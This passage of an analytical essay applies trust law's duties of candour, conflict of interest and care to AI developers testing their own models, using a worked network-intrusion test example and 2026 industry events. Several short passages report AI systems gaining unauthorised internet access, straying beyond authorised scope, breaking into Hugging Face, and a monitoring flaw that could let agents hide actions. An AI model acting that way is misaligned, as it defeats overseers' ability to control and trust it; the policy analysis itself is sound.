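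The case for disclosing mistakes rests on more than a technicality of company law. A fiduciary who conceals his mistakes keeps the beneficiary from deciding whether to keep relying on him. The public cannot dismiss a developer, but its representatives can decide whether to let the company keep testing its own models without supervision, and they need to know about the company's failures to decide well.

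### What counts as material

A fiduciary's duty of candour covers only material facts. The standard American account of materiality comes from Basic v. Levinson (1988). During 1977 and 1978, the company Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was discussing a merger with another company. Shareholders who sold after the first denial missed an offer of $46 a share in December 1978, and they sued.

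The U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it significant as part of the "total mix" of available information. When an event may never happen, its materiality depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The court agreed with a judge that a merger is the most important event in a small company's life because it is the company's "death". Merger talks can therefore be material early on, even though most early talks fail.

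Basic wanted a simpler test, under which talks would become material only once the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. Its supporters argued that news of tentative talks could raise false hopes. The court replied that this treated investors as "nitwits" who could not understand that a merger might fall through. It also rejected the argument that early talks often need secrecy, because secrecy may affect when a company has to disclose information but not how important that information is to investors.

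AI developers should keep these questions apart too. Managers may have a good reason to delay announcing the network test, such as giving hospitals time to fix their software, but that reason doesn't justify claiming that the test does not matter.

However, the court also worried that if the standard of materiality were too low, companies might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Developers run many tests, and a hospital that received every result would probably stop reading them.

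Materiality does not create a duty to speak either. Basic was sued because it had spoken and, according to the shareholders, had said something false. An English ruling of 2026 makes a similar distinction. Solicitors Journal's *Implied misrepresentation claim survives strike out in Bromcom v Arbor Education Partners* reports that the High Court threw out a claim that a software supplier had a freestanding duty to disclose its true financial position when bidding for public work. The court let most of the case go to trial, including the claim of implied misrepresentation. Likewise, a developer that announces that its new model has passed its safety tests no longer has a stranger's right to stay silent. If the model failed the network test, the announcement is at best a half-truth.

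### How an uncertain result can matter

Suppose the network test comes back positive. Before the test, the developer's staff thought there was a 2% chance that the model could break into well-defended networks outside the laboratory. The test detects this ability 80% of the time when the model has it. It also gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the model lacks it, perhaps because the practice networks are easier to enter than real ones.

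It helps to imagine 1,000 models like this one.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless models | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 models that test positive, only 16 are dangerous. The chance that this one is dangerous is therefore

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 14%.

The managers could truthfully say that the result is probably a false alarm. It is still material, as the hospital's position shows. Suppose that if the model is dangerous and the developer releases it, the hospital has a 5% chance of suffering an attack that costs $10 million, and that it could prevent this by spending $30,000 on better defences. Before the test, its expected loss was 0.02 × 0.05 × $10 million = $10,000, so the defences were not worth the money. After the test, its expected loss is about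 0.14 × 0.05 × $10 million = $70,000, and they are. A fact that reverses a sensible person's decision is material even if the danger is most likely not there. (Canterbury's risk of paralysis was only about 1%.)

If a successful attack would cost the hospital only $100,000, its expected loss after the test would be about $700. The same 14% would not justify the defences, so the hospital would have little use for the finding. Multiplying probability by magnitude is only the simplest way to weigh the two together, and people who especially fear disasters may want to hear about smaller chances of one.

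An uncertain result can also mislead people. If the developer announces only that the model tested positive on an "80% accurate" test, many readers will conclude that there is an 80% chance of danger. To work out that the chance is 14%, they also need the false alarm rate and the initial estimate of the danger. And if developers had to announce every positive result from such tests, the public would hear roughly six false alarms for every correct warning, and might soon ignore them all.

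Some results do not warrant an announcement. If the staff find that someone had accidentally given the model the network's password, the positive result is no longer evidence of what they were testing for. It may also be reasonable to wait for a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, another positive result would raise the chance of danger to about 57%, and a negative result would lower it to about 3.5%. Waiting two days for this would probably do no harm, but waiting three months would be much harder to defend, especially if the company releases the model in the meantime.

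The developer could also tell a competent government body immediately and the public later. Officials who understand the test are unlikely to mistake 14% for 80%. This would address most of the worry about misleading people without letting the managers withhold the result.

### Three disclosures in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had caused breaches during tests. In August OpenAI learned of a June incident involving access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it told the government on 10 September. Google confirmed an incident from May in September, after a press report.

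OpenAI's case has two delays, one before the company learned of the incident in August and one before it told the government. Candour applies only to the second, since OpenAI could not have disclosed what it did not know. That delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on the day in August when OpenAI learned of the incident. A company needs some time to establish what happened, and a hasty report might have named the wrong system or cause. But a trustee who discovered that someone had been in C's house would usually tell her what he knew before finishing his investigation, and he could correct it later.

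Google confirmed the incident about four months after it happened. If its staff had known since May, a reporter rather than the company decided when the public would hear. Confirming a true report is better than denying it, as Basic did, but a company that only confirms reports won't disclose the incidents that no reporter finds, which a duty to volunteer information is meant to cover.

Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI had acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The timing makes a causal link plausible but doesn't prove one. If OpenAI's trouble did prompt Anthropic to look for and report similar problems, that is an argument for disclosure, because one company's candour helped to uncover what another had missed. The date of an announcement doesn't show how long a company has known about a problem, so companies that want credit for candour should also say when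 they found it.

Judging companies only by what they announce would also be unfair to those that announce the most. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have hidden what it found.

### What the reporting laws require

Legislators have started to require some of this disclosure. The table compares the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union with what a duty of candour would require.

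| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in imminent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) | A safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | The state |
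| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Duty of candour | Any material fact | In time for the beneficiary to use it | The beneficiary |

The California and New York laws set fixed deadlines, which is an advantage over the duty of candour. Managers can argue for weeks about whether a hospital still has time to use a warning, but they can't argue about whether 15 days have passed. If OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident on the last day of August, it reported within California's ordinary limit but well outside New York's. (These are only yardsticks. Whether any of the three laws covers such an incident depends on its definitions.)

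These triggers are much narrower than materiality. The network test is not an incident under any of these rules, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The model did what the staff asked, on a practice network. SB 53 does cover one kind of event without an injury, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If the developer considers the danger catastrophic, some account of the network test might therefore reach officials. The hospital might learn of it on the day of the release, too late to prepare.

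*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider system before any of the three laws was in force. Developers would report evidence of dangerous abilities, the results of safety tests before and after release, and near misses. The network test would clearly qualify. Governments would receive all of this, along with commercially sensitive details of how companies build their models. Independent experts would receive only the information about risks and safeguards, as would other developers that contributed their own reports.

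Under this proposal, as under the three laws, most reports do not go directly to the public. Trust law allows a similar arrangement. Section 82 lets a trustee with many beneficiaries keep a fairly representative group of them informed instead of writing to everyone. A government can represent the public in this way if it has the expertise to understand the reports and passes on what people need. Kolt and colleagues list technical competence, secure handling of information and independence among the qualities that official recipients should have, and admit that governments would need significant time and talent to build their capacity. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so if the state's officials do nothing with a report, the hospital is no better off than if the developer had stayed silent.

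All these rules also depend on someone inside the company recognising that an incident has occurred. New York's 72-hour period begins only when the developer determines this, so it does not begin if staff record the incident as a software fault.

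## What follows from developers assessing the risks of their own products?

The employees who decide whether an event was a safety incident or a software fault work for the company that would have to report it. Likewise, the staff who designed the network test also decide what a 14% chance of danger means for the launch, and a bad verdict would cost their employer money. Even a strict duty to disclose material facts will achieve little if the people who judge which facts are material have a reason to decide that none are.

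### What a conflict of interest is

Suppose a university vice-president asks an engineering professor to join a committee that awards research grants. She tells him she plans to apply for one herself, and he suggests that she take no part in decisions about her own proposal. In his commentary on *Taking a Position of Influence*, the philosopher Michael Davis thinks much of the problem would remain. The other proposals compete with hers for the same limited fund, so she has a reason to judge them harshly and may do so without noticing. She may also overcorrect and judge them too kindly. Davis writes, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve."

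Davis defines a conflict of interest as an interest, loyalty or pressure that makes a competent person's judgment less reliable than it would otherwise be. Someone with a conflict need not have acted badly, or even have judged wrongly. A thermometer above a radiator sometimes shows the right temperature, but nobody should rely on it. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, explain that lawyers don't blame a colleague for having a conflict, only for going ahead without dealing with it. Likewise, saying that an AI developer has a conflict of interest is not an accusation of dishonesty.

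Davis's formal definition also requires that the person already have a duty to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf. A cheesemonger who praises his own cheese to sell it has no conflict of interest, because nobody expects him to judge it for them. So a developer's commercial interest cannot by itself prove that the developer owes the public anything. But a company that publishes a risk rating and invites legislators and hospitals to rely on it has arguably taken on the job of judging for them, at least in that document. Unlike Davis, *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) defines conflicts as threats to good judgment "in the broadest terms", which might cover developers that have not invited anyone to rely on their assessments.

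### Why trustees may not profit even when nobody loses

Trust law's strict rule on conflicts of interest goes back to the Chancery case *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A man left a lease of a market's profits to a trustee for the benefit of a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused. The lease covered only the market's profits, so he could not seize goods if the rent went unpaid and would have to rely on the tenant's promise, which a child could not give. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

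The child had apparently lost nothing, because the landlord would not have given her the lease anyway. The Lord Chancellor still ordered the trustee to give her the lease and the profits he had made since the renewal. He admitted that this might seem hard on the trustee, "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought that if trustees could keep such leases, few landlords would renew one for a child. A trustee who wanted the lease for himself would be unlikely to press the landlord to renew it for the child.

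The rule also spares judges an inquiry they would usually get wrong. The Lord Chancellor said he did not find fraud, but Hicks (2010), in *The Remedial Principle of Keech v. Sandford Reconsidered*, thinks he probably never looked for any, since it made no difference to the outcome. Hicks also cites Lord Eldon, a later Lord Chancellor, who estimated that the court could not detect wrongdoing in "ninety-nine cases out of a hundred", which means a rule that required proof of bad faith would have caught almost no wrongdoers.

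Both reasons apply to AI developers. A company that profits from a reassuring result may not look very hard for an alarming one, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it interpreted an ambiguous result honestly. So if developers are fiduciaries of the public, a developer that gains from rating its own model has a conflict of interest even if the rating is right.

But a strict rule could do little harm in Keech's case, where the worst that could happen was that the lease lapsed. If a similar rule stopped developers from testing their own models, the public would lose the tests. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the judgment of the results. The developer may run the network test, but it should not make the final decision on whether the result is good enough for a launch from which it will profit.

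### Eliminate, neutralise or stop

Lange requires a developer with a conflict of interest towards its users to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it so that it doesn't affect judgment, or stop the conflicted activity. The same requirement would apply to a developer assessing the risks of its own products.

The professor can remove her conflict by declining the seat or giving up her application. A developer will want to sell its models as long as it remains a business, but it can hand a particular decision to someone who has no stake in the sale. It can also remove smaller conflicts, for example by not tying the head of testing's bonus to launching a model on time.

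Lange proposes neutralisation through separate teams, independent review, records of the reasons for each decision, and named people who answer for it. He worries that these measures may fail to protect users, because developers train assistants on the same signals that bring in money. The measures look more promising for risk testing, because the result of the network test and the revenue from the launch are separate, as a financial adviser's advice and her commission are. A company can at least try to keep the revenue from influencing the result.

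Separate teams may not be enough to remove the conflict of interest. Davis and Johnston report that when one lawyer has a conflict, the profession generally treats every lawyer in the firm as having it. By that standard, a safety department separate from the sales department still has the company's conflict, especially if its staff own shares.

According to Lange, a company that relies on a flawed measure has failed in care. If it knows about the flaw and leaves it alone because correcting it would cost money, it has failed in loyalty. Suppose the developer's staff learn that their practice network cannot reveal attacks that take more than a day. Relying on it until then was a mistake that anyone might make. But if the managers keep using the short test because a longer one would delay the launch, they have put their own interests first.

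If attempts to neutralise a developer's conflict of interest fail, the developer has to stop releasing models on the strength of its own risk assessments, because that is the conflicted activity. It should keep testing, since ending the tests would leave everyone knowing less about the risks.

Davis allows a fourth response to a conflict of interest. If the conflict is not too serious and avoiding it would be burdensome, a professional may go ahead with her client's informed consent, as long as this would not bring her profession into disrepute. American lawyers have a similar rule, but a client cannot consent to one lawyer representing both sides of a lawsuit. The public cannot give such consent. A legislature might consent to self-assessment on the public's behalf, but only if it understood how much the developers' judgment was likely to suffer.

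### Where the conflict can affect the result

A developer doesn't need to falsify anything to get a reassuring result. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), a company that sponsors a drug trial can influence its outcome through the framing of the question, the design, the conduct, the analysis, the selective reporting of good results and the "spin" in the conclusions. AI developers make similar decisions:

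| Decision | How a reassuring answer could come about without a lie | Counterpart in a drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | Staff test the model on office networks and never on a hospital's | Framing of the question |
| How hard to probe | They stop after ten attempts | Design and conduct |
| Where the threshold sits | They call the model dangerous only if it succeeds in half its attempts | Design |
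| How to read ambiguous results | They repeat bad results and accept good ones | Analysis |
| What to publish, and when | The summary stresses the safeguards, and the details come out after the launch | Selective reporting and "spin" |

Small choices, such as how many times to run a test, can determine whether a developer detects a danger. Suppose the model breaks into the practice network in 5% of its attempts. If the staff run ten attempts, the chance that they see no break-in is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they run a hundred, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A team that stops at ten and sees no break-in can truthfully report that it found no evidence of danger.

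Repeating a test can have the same effect. The network test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. Suppose the staff retest every model that tests positive, accept every negative result, and call a model dangerous only if both tests are positive. If the errors are independent, they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models and miss 36% instead of 20%. If they instead retest only the models that test negative and treat a single positive as decisive, they catch 1 − 0.2² = 96% of dangerous models, but false alarms rise from 10% to 19%.

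A company testing its own product can defend either accepting the first result or repeating the test, and repeating it often sounds prudent. But if the company chooses after seeing the first result, it can usually find a respectable reason for the answer it wants. This is a good argument for making it write down the number of attempts, the threshold and the rule for repeats before testing starts.

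### Evidence from drug trials

Medical researchers have studied this kind of self-assessment for decades. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers, most of which compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

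Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 other studies found that it worked, about 76 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

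The industry studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks miss some of the bias. If the same is true of AI, an expert could find nothing wrong with the methods in a developer's safety report and still have reason to doubt its conclusions.

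Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, seems to overstate the case in calling this "definitive evidence" of bias. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on overall conclusions. Some of the gap may also be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed. The finding that matters most for AI, whether sponsors report fewer harms, was inconclusive. It came from only four papers, and its confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

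Bringing in other funders may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be higher than for trials in general, because highly cited trials are probably more likely to have found that something works.

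### Why it isn't enough to admit the conflict

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the conflict of interest so they can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can make things worse. Cain's dissertation gives the details of an experiment with 147 students, some of whom guessed how much money was in six jars of coins. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and wrote down a suggestion for the guessers.

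The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was too high. In one version of the experiment, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this conflict to the guesser. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, without disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, with disclosure |
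|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. The guessers trusted the suggestions somewhat less, but not enough to make up for the added exaggeration, and their errors grew. Their average guess was close to the true average only because high and low errors cancelled out. Cain suggests that advisers who know the guessers have been warned feel less guilty about misleading them, and may also exaggerate to offset the suspicion they expect.

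One weakness of the experiment is that students tended to underestimate the value of the coins in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes nearer the truth than honest advice. Cain reports that a second experiment, with 261 participants and guesses about house prices, had similar effects on earnings. Still, a student risks much less by misleading a stranger about some coins than a company does by misleading a government about a cyberweapon.

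In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated and extended the experiment. He found that disclosure may help when the adviser knows only a little more than the layperson but does harm when the gap is large. The gap between a developer and most of the public is very large. Disclosure improved people's decisions when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, and having one mattered more than anything else he tested. But people were poor judges of when they needed one, which suggests that governments should routinely arrange independent assessments rather than wait for the public to ask.

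Disclosure can also discourage people from accepting conflicts of interest. In three experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were less likely to accept it if they had to disclose it. A developer can't avoid its interest in selling models, but it can choose not to give its head of testing a launch bonus, and it might well drop the bonus if it had to make it public.

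### The doctor who is also a researcher

A doctor who runs a clinical trial is the closest professional parallel to a developer that tests its own model. She understands the treatment better than the people who receive it, she interprets the results, and a successful trial helps her career. Golde was also both doctor and researcher when he arranged research on the cells of his patient John Moore.

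*Fiduciary Obligation in Clinical Research* (Miller and Weijer, 2006) argues that such a doctor is the fiduciary of the people in her trial, even if they were not her patients before. Under *clinical equipoise*, the most widely accepted standard for her duty of care, she may assign people to one treatment or another only if medical experts as a group are uncertain which is better. This partly removes her conflict of interest by replacing her opinion with that of people who mostly gain nothing from her trial.

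A developer could adopt a similar standard by not calling a model safe if competent outside experts who have seen the evidence seriously dispute that it is. Doctors can argue about equipoise because they can read one another's studies, so the developer would have to show those experts its results.

Miller and Weijer also cite the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, which puts the well-being of the subject before "the interests of science and society". Noble aims can distort judgment as much as money can. A developer's staff may want to release a model because it would speed up medical research, and that gives them another reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably.

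E. H. Morreim called the fiduciary view of researchers "a misguided idea" in the title of a 2005 article. A critic can point out that a trial exists to produce knowledge for future patients, so a doctor who follows its protocol cannot be single-mindedly loyal to each participant. The parallel between researchers and AI developers is also imperfect, because people agree to join a trial and can leave it, while the hospital's patients have no such relationship with the developer.

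### Developers' own ratings in 2026

Developers publish many of their risk ratings in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be true, since a model can give significant help without helping to create a new kind of weapon. But Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it.

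In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. Davis remarks that people tend to favour their own work, and a model that rates work by a closely related model may have a similar bias for purely technical reasons. It is also unclear which answer would suit the company, since a high figure impresses investors and a low one reassures regulators. Readers who know about the conflict of interest therefore can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down, or by how much. Outside raters could check for bias by scoring a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

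A company's assessment of its own product sometimes seems to go against its interests. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber risk under OpenAI's own framework. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. A company that always chose the most profitable reading probably would not have done this, so the rating is evidence that self-assessment can produce unwelcome answers.

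The Critical rating is weaker evidence than it looks. It also advertises how capable the model is, and OpenAI described Astra as the state of the art in cybersecurity. The company had just been through the Hugging Face affair, which gave it a reason to appear cautious, much as the professor might be too kind to her rivals. OpenAI also decided which safeguards were sufficient for a release, which began two days after the rating. We can't tell from one severe rating how many borderline models received milder ones.

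A better test would compare developers' ratings with those of outsiders who ran the same tests on the same models, with neither side seeing the other's results first. Nobody seems to have done this on anything like the scale of the Cochrane review. The closest examples are occasional outside checks, such as David Rein's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems, which revealed new weaknesses. But an Anthropic employee new to those systems might have found them too, so his success does not show that Anthropic missed them because of a conflict of interest.

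### "Nobody else could do it"

Developers can reply that they have to assess their own models because only they have the expertise and access. This is partly true. The engineers who built a training system often know best how it could go wrong, and a company has good security reasons not to give an unreleased model to everyone who asks.

The vice-president had a similar reason for wanting the professor on his committee, since she was a respected researcher. Davis suggests reminding him that the cemeteries are full of indispensable men, a remark he attributes to Charles de Gaulle. Outsiders such as Rein and the UK AI Security Institute have shown that developers are not the only ones with expertise. A developer that refuses outsiders access cannot then cite their ignorance as a reason to judge alone. Lange makes a similar point about companies that say monitoring harm to users would cost too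 much. He thinks they should have to submit that claim to independent reviewers who can see the data and publish what they find.

Where the reply is right, developers can't eliminate the conflict by moving all testing outside the company, but they may still be able to neutralise it. Their staff can run the tests under rules they fixed in advance, give the raw results to outside auditors or embedded evaluators, and let someone with no stake in the launch make the final rating. A car company's engineers know more about its brakes than anyone else, but this doesn't entitle them to decide how many crashes are acceptable.

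A developer that also rejects these measures has reached the last step in Lange's sequence, and if it owes the public loyalty, it may have to withhold the model. Similarly, being the best judge of engineering on campus does not entitle the professor to keep both her seat and her application.

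## Does trusteeship require acting on the knowledge as well as disclosing it?

If B notices a leak in the roof of the house he holds in trust for C, he has to get it repaired. Telling C about it is not enough, because B controls the house and the money for its upkeep, and C cannot arrange the repair herself. A developer that publishes the result of the network test and then releases the model unchanged has likewise disclosed the risk without acting on it.

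### Duties that forbid and duties that command

Lawyers agree that B must mend the roof, but they disagree about whether this is a *fiduciary* duty. On the narrower view, which judges took in Breen v Williams, the only fiduciary duties are prohibitions on acting under a conflict of interest and on making an unauthorised profit. B's duty to mend the roof then comes from the rest of trust law, which requires trustees to protect the trust property and to run the trust with reasonable care.

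Bristol and West v Mothew, the English case on "single-minded loyalty", separates care from loyalty. A solicitor acting for both a lender and house buyers told the lender that the buyers were not borrowing from anyone else, overlooking information he had to the contrary. The Court of Appeal held that he had been careless but not disloyal. Lord Justice Millett wrote that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" is not unfaithful.

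Other judges have been more willing to find fiduciary duties that require action. McInerney had to show her patient the medical file, and Fassihi should have disclosed his own misconduct to his company. Lange also recognizes both prohibitions and requirements, with the duty of loyalty prohibiting conflicted action and the duty of care requiring the fiduciary to investigate.

An argument for the narrower view is that people can fully obey a prohibition but can never finish obeying a command to promote the beneficiary's interests, since a house held in trust could always be repaired further. But a trustee who took nothing for himself and let the house fall down would break no prohibition. Defenders of the narrower view can answer that he would still be liable under his other duties. For trustees, then, the dispute affects what a court can order more than whether the house gets repaired.

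This distinction matters more for AI developers, because nobody has drawn up a trust deed for AI risk and no body of trust law supplies the other duties. If a developer is the public's fiduciary only in the narrower sense, it must not endanger people for profit by releasing the network-breaking model. Any duty to repair the model's safeguards would have to come from a promise or from the ordinary duty not to harm people. That ordinary duty still requires a lot of the developer, because it made the model, unlike B, who did not cause the rain.

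### Five increasingly demanding duties

A developer might have to investigate a danger, disclose it, reduce it, withhold or delay the model, or give up control of the decision. Fiduciary theory adds much more to some of these duties than to others.

Ordinary care already requires a developer to investigate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lost its cargo while sailing without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly sailed without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo, so the lack of one was still a breach of the duty of care. Similarly, a developer can't excuse its failure to test for network attacks by showing that its rivals don't test either, just as doctors' customs were no excuse in Canterbury's case. The paper also cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima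 disaster, which found that the way the industry was run encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

Under fiduciary theory, failing to look is also wrong in itself. Lange holds that a fiduciary who could have learned something relevant and didn't is in breach even if her decisions turn out to be correct. If a developer never tests a model and by luck nobody gets hurt, nobody can sue it for negligence, but it has still failed anyone to whom it owes a fiduciary duty.

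Disclosure may be enough when the people warned of a danger can deal with it themselves. For example, a hospital with three months' notice of a possible attack can patch its software. But it can't retrain the AI model, so if the flaw is one that only the developer can repair, the hospital remains exposed even after a warning.

The duty to reduce the danger comes almost entirely from the ordinary duty not to harm. Trust law is a poor model for it, because a trustee who has a roof repaired pays for the work out of the trust's money and does not normally have to use his own. There is no public fund for repairing AI safeguards, and few people would think the developer should bill the public for the work.

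The duties of care and loyalty can require different decisions about whether to delay a model. Suppose the launch is so close that hospitals have no time to improve their defences, but a three-month delay would let the developer remove the danger. The delay would cost the company $200 million in profit and its customers $30 million in benefits. After the positive network test, each hospital's expected loss from a release is about $70,000.

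On the simplest account of ordinary care, which fits the tugboat case, the developer must wait if the expected harm exceeds the total cost of waiting, $230 million. A loyal trustee may not count her own lost profit, so she must wait if the expected harm exceeds the customers' share of that cost, $30 million.

| Hospitals at risk | Expected harm from release | What ordinary care requires | What loyalty requires |
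|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $21 million | May release | May release |
| 1,000 | $70 million | May release | Wait |
| 5,000 | $350 million | Wait | Wait |

Whether the developer is a fiduciary matters only in the case with 1,000 hospitals. It may matter even less than that case suggests, because many people think it wrong to expose strangers to a serious danger for profit, even if the profit exceeds the expected harm. When the danger is very large, a developer has to hold the model back whether or not it is a trustee.

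Fiduciary theory adds most to the case for giving up control. A trustee with a conflict of interest can ask a court to decide for her, and loyalty gives her a reason to do so because the conflict makes her own judgment unreliable. The ordinary duty not to harm gives a weaker reason. For example, drivers must brake in time, but they need not let someone else decide when. Trustees also can't hand their discretion to whomever they like. If a developer left the decision to its largest investor, someone with a conflict of interest would still be making it.

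### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work, and Anthropic also withdrew a promise to do so. The August and early September entries below draw on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* covers Anthropic's steps in November.

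| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards | Competitors with comparable models | Development, with published safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| August | OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Apparently other training, and the products on sale |
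| From 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests | Its Critical rating for cyber risk | Astra's other functions, and full cyber functions for a small group of testers |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Apparently the products on sale |
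| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Apparently the sale of GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January | To improve safeguards; the company said there had been no incident | The products on sale |

OpenAI's September pause resembles a trustee mending the roof. Before resuming training, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several other weaknesses during an earlier review.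 One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

When OpenAI released Astra, it restricted access to the model's most dangerous functions. This keeps those functions from criminals while letting most customers benefit from the rest of the model. It also lets OpenAI choose who gets the best tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks, and so whose networks are likely to become safer first.

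Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra went further, but a company that cancels a release can still use the model internally. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, drew a similar distinction in September. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A ban on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had never meant to release the more capable model behind it. For such a model, the duty to hold back has to cover training and internal use.

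In February, Anthropic replaced a duty to stop with a duty to disclose. It now publishes its plans and risk assessments, but it need not pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. This position is reasonable if a company owes the public only information, but harder to defend if it owes the public protection, because a competitor's dangerous model does not make the company's own model safer.

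### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down after all, for two reasons (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

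Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

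In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to slow AI development and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

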